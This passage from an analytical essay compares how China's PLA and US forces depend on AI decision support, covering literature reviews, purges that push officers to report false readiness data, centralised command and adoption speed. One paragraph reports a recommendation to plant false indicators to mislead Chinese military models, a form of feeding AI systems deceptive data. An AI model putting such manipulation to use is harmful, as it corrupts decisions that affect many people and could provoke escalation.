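| Material | 130 journal articles, 59 of them studied closely | More than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries |
| Selection | Keyword search of a national database, then a closer look at articles on obstacles | 16 journals, mostly technical, plus keyword searches of military media |
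| Writers | PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59; others came from industry and civilian universities | Chosen to capture PLA-affiliated research |
| Depth of reading | All 130 in full | Some only as abstracts or summaries |

The articles Bresnick reviewed included essays on strategic stability and on the ethics and law of military AI. The RAND team drew on journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where engineers would rarely discuss how wars start. A warning near the end of an article might also be missing from its abstract. But Bresnick focused on articles that discussed obstacles, so his sample would make Chinese experts look more worried than they are on average.

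The RAND study itself contains an exception. Shi Haiming and colleagues, of the National University of Defense Technology, warn that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for military action abroad by a "hegemonic country", plainly the United States. PLA authors may find it easier to publish a warning about escalation when another country's weapons would cause it.

Wang and colleagues say they can't tell why the subject is so rare. PLA researchers may not be interested, they may discuss it only in classified journals, or they may leave it to civilians. Opinion could also have changed between the two periods, or censorship could have tightened. To find out, someone would have to repeat Bresnick's search on articles from 2024 and 2025. It is fair to say that PLA writers are candid about technical flaws, but there isn't yet enough evidence to say that they ignore escalation.

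Candid discussion of AI's problems extends to fairly senior levels of the PLA. Colville, in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, describes a journal article by researchers from the commission's Joint Staff. They write of a "trust crisis" because users can't see how AI reaches its conclusions, and ask whether the operator, the developer or the state should answer for a war crime. Colville cautions that the PLA may have published the article to send foreigners a signal or to mislead them.

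### Officers with little to check it against

China has not fought a war for a long time, so the PLA's officers have little combat experience and its software has little combat data. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* argues that China uses AI-driven wargames and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience.

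Simulation is an especially poor substitute for real experience if officers and software train on the same simulation. Suppose its designers assume that damaged ports reopen within two days. A planning tool trained on it will schedule supplies accordingly, and an officer who has played the same game fifty times will find the schedule normal. His approval adds little because he has learned the same assumption. An officer who had once waited two weeks for a port to reopen might object.

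The party's criticism of its officers also suggests that the PLA is more exposed to over-reliance. According to Wang and colleagues, the PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for such weaknesses. An officer who can't judge a situation alone gains the most from a good recommendation but is also the least able to recognise a bad one.

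The institute's commentary goes further and describes China as already over-reliant on AI. It doesn't identify a PLA headquarters that depends on an AI system, so its claim is better read as a forecast. It also recommends that the United States plant false indicators to mislead Chinese models. These might disrupt a Chinese war plan, but in a crisis they could also convince Beijing that an attack was coming.

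### The purges and false reports

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. By August, five of the six members whom Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career in discipline inspection. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

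Lim thinks the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both stem from Xi's distrust of his commanders, and that Xi hopes machines can make up for the ones he has removed. The timing only partly supports this. Xi called for faster military use of AI in 2017, and the procurement requests that CSET studied date from 2023 and 2024, so the removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli can't have prompted either. Xi's distrust may well predate the investigations, but the American example shows that a military with a full set of trusted generals would want AI too.

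His argument about data is more persuasive. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report good news, and planning software that relies on their reports will reproduce the exaggeration. Suppose a landing needs 350 working amphibious vehicles. Each brigade has 100 and reports that 90 are ready, but only 70 are. The software assigns four brigades, which should supply 360 vehicles but actually supply 280, leaving the landing 70 short. The software's arithmetic was right, so a better algorithm wouldn't help. With honest reports, the same software would have assigned a fifth brigade.

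The leadership knows that units lie. The commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in disciplinary rules it issued at the end of 2025. *PLA Daily* also published 77 articles about data for AI in 2025, up from nine in 2018. But Lim found no article saying that frightened officers could corrupt the data on which military AI depends.

Lim offers two explanations for the silence. Either nobody in the institution has seen the connection, or nobody can print it, since it would imply that Xi's campaign is the source of the problem. He considers the second damaging enough, because an army can't openly debate or train against a problem it can't name. That constraint applies to the newspaper, but officers could still discuss the problem in classified reports. The PLA can also improve its data without mentioning AI, if the new rules make officers more honest.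 It is doubtful that they will, because a harsher punishment for false reports gives an officer who has already lied more reason to hide it.

Lim notes that AI systems that find ships or aircraft from sensor data are much less vulnerable to this problem, because nobody's career depends on what a radar records. Sensors could also expose false reports. If a vehicle automatically logged its engine hours and faults, its brigade would find it harder to claim falsely that the vehicle was ready.

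Politics could distort the software more directly. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the US security company Recorded Future, warns that PLA intelligence analysis will become less objective if analysts use models fitted to party ideology. For instance, a model that had learned never to describe Taiwan's public as hostile to unification would be a poor guide to how hard the island would resist. The RAND team found no PLA article specifically about making military AI politically reliable, and suggests that the PLA may simply assume that it is.

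### New equipment left in storage

The PLA seems to use much less AI than its theorists would like, which limits how much it can depend on it. Wang and colleagues found many reports of units using AI for logistics, teaching and simulated training. But they found only concepts in PLA publications for using AI to speed up the cycle from observation to action, with no concrete applications or results. Chieh Chung, a Taiwanese defence researcher quoted in 聯合新聞網's *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢*, says the PLA's AI for understanding the battlefield is moving from theory to trials with front-line units.

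Some units may trust new technology too little. In May 2026 *PLA Daily* complained that troops lacked confidence in their systems and worked poorly with them, according to *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*, a report in the Vietnamese outlet Tiền Phong. Some units treated new equipment as treasure and kept it carefully stored. The article named no units, didn't say how common this was, and was mostly about weapons and unmanned systems.

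The insistence on the commander's responsibility might encourage such caution. If an officer will take the blame for whatever the machine does, the safest course for his career is not to use it. His staff will then keep practising the manual methods they would need if the software failed.

Leaving equipment in storage protects the PLA from over-reliance only while the practice lasts, and it keeps units from learning where the equipment fails. If war came and high command ordered everyone to use the new tools, officers would first discover the tools' faults in battle, as many American staffs did with language models during the Iran campaign, although those staffs could at least ask experienced Maven users for help.

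### When one headquarters decides for everyone

The PLA's command is more centralised than that of US forces, and it isn't clear whether this makes a software error more or less dangerous. Suppose the software falsely warns ten missile brigades that an attack is under way. If each brigade commander decides independently and has a 10 per cent chance of believing the warning, the chance that at least one acts on it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If a single headquarters decides for all ten, and checks carefully enough to have only a 5 per cent chance of believing the warning, the chance of any launch falls to 5 per cent.

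But when the headquarters is wrong, all ten brigades are wrong. If the brigades decided independently, the chance of all ten making the same mistake would be one in 10 billion. Central control is safer in a crisis, when one mistaken launch could start a war, and riskier during a war, when the PLA could survive the loss of one brigade but not of ten. Shared software narrows this difference, because ten commanders who read the same false summary won't judge it independently.

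Central control also determines who can object to a plan. US doctrine favours mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. A US captain can therefore ignore a plan that sends trucks across a destroyed bridge, while a Chinese captain under tighter control may have to report the damage and wait for orders from a headquarters whose display still shows the bridge intact.

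AI could narrow this difference from the American side. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose using AI to condense field data for commanders and to distil their guidance for subordinates. Both would have much less to read, but they would communicate through software in both directions, and an error in a summary could mislead both of them. The PLA might meanwhile become less centralized in practice if it adopts the "micro-decision centres" that some of its writers propose.

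### The two militaries compared

| | PLA | US forces | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | No major war since 1979; relies on exercises and simulation | Recent combat, including a large air campaign with Maven, but none against a comparable power since long before AI | How well either staff would spot a bad plan in a war over Taiwan |
| Delegation of authority | Centralized; proposals to let units act on preset rules | Subordinates have more freedom to depart from a plan | Whether PLA officers may overrule software, and how often Americans do |
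| Incentives to report error | Purges reward good news; the military press criticises unnamed units | Congress, courts and reporters can expose mistakes, but the Pentagon has held back its findings on Minab | How many AI errors each military has recorded |
| Speed of adoption | Many prototypes, few confirmed systems in service | More than 100,000 Maven users and a 30-day target for new models | How many PLA headquarters use AI to plan |

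US forces are more exposed at present, mainly because they are adopting AI faster. They have a widely used system that is replacing older ones, and they have cut the number of people who test such systems. American officers have the advantage of having seen software fail in combat, but this is easy to overrate because they were fighting Iran, which could not hide its forces or jam American networks as well as China could.

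The difference in how the two militaries report errors could matter more over time, because a military that hears about its mistakes can correct them. The public knows about the Minab school because American officials talked to reporters, and the changes to Maven followed. If PLA software made a similar mistake in an exercise, an officer would have to report it to superiors who may be in acting posts and afraid for their careers. The American advantage can also shrink, because officers have less reason to speak up when the Pentagon delays inquiries and treats testing as an obstacle.

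Almost all the evidence about the Chinese military comes from writings, while much of the evidence about the American military comes from a war. No public experiment seems to have given PLA officers a test like the one West Point cadets took. Horowitz and Kahn's survey included Chinese city-dwellers but did not test officers. Even a few credible accounts of PLA exercises in which a staff rejected the software's plan, or had to finish planning without the software, would be more informative than many more articles on the commander's final authority.
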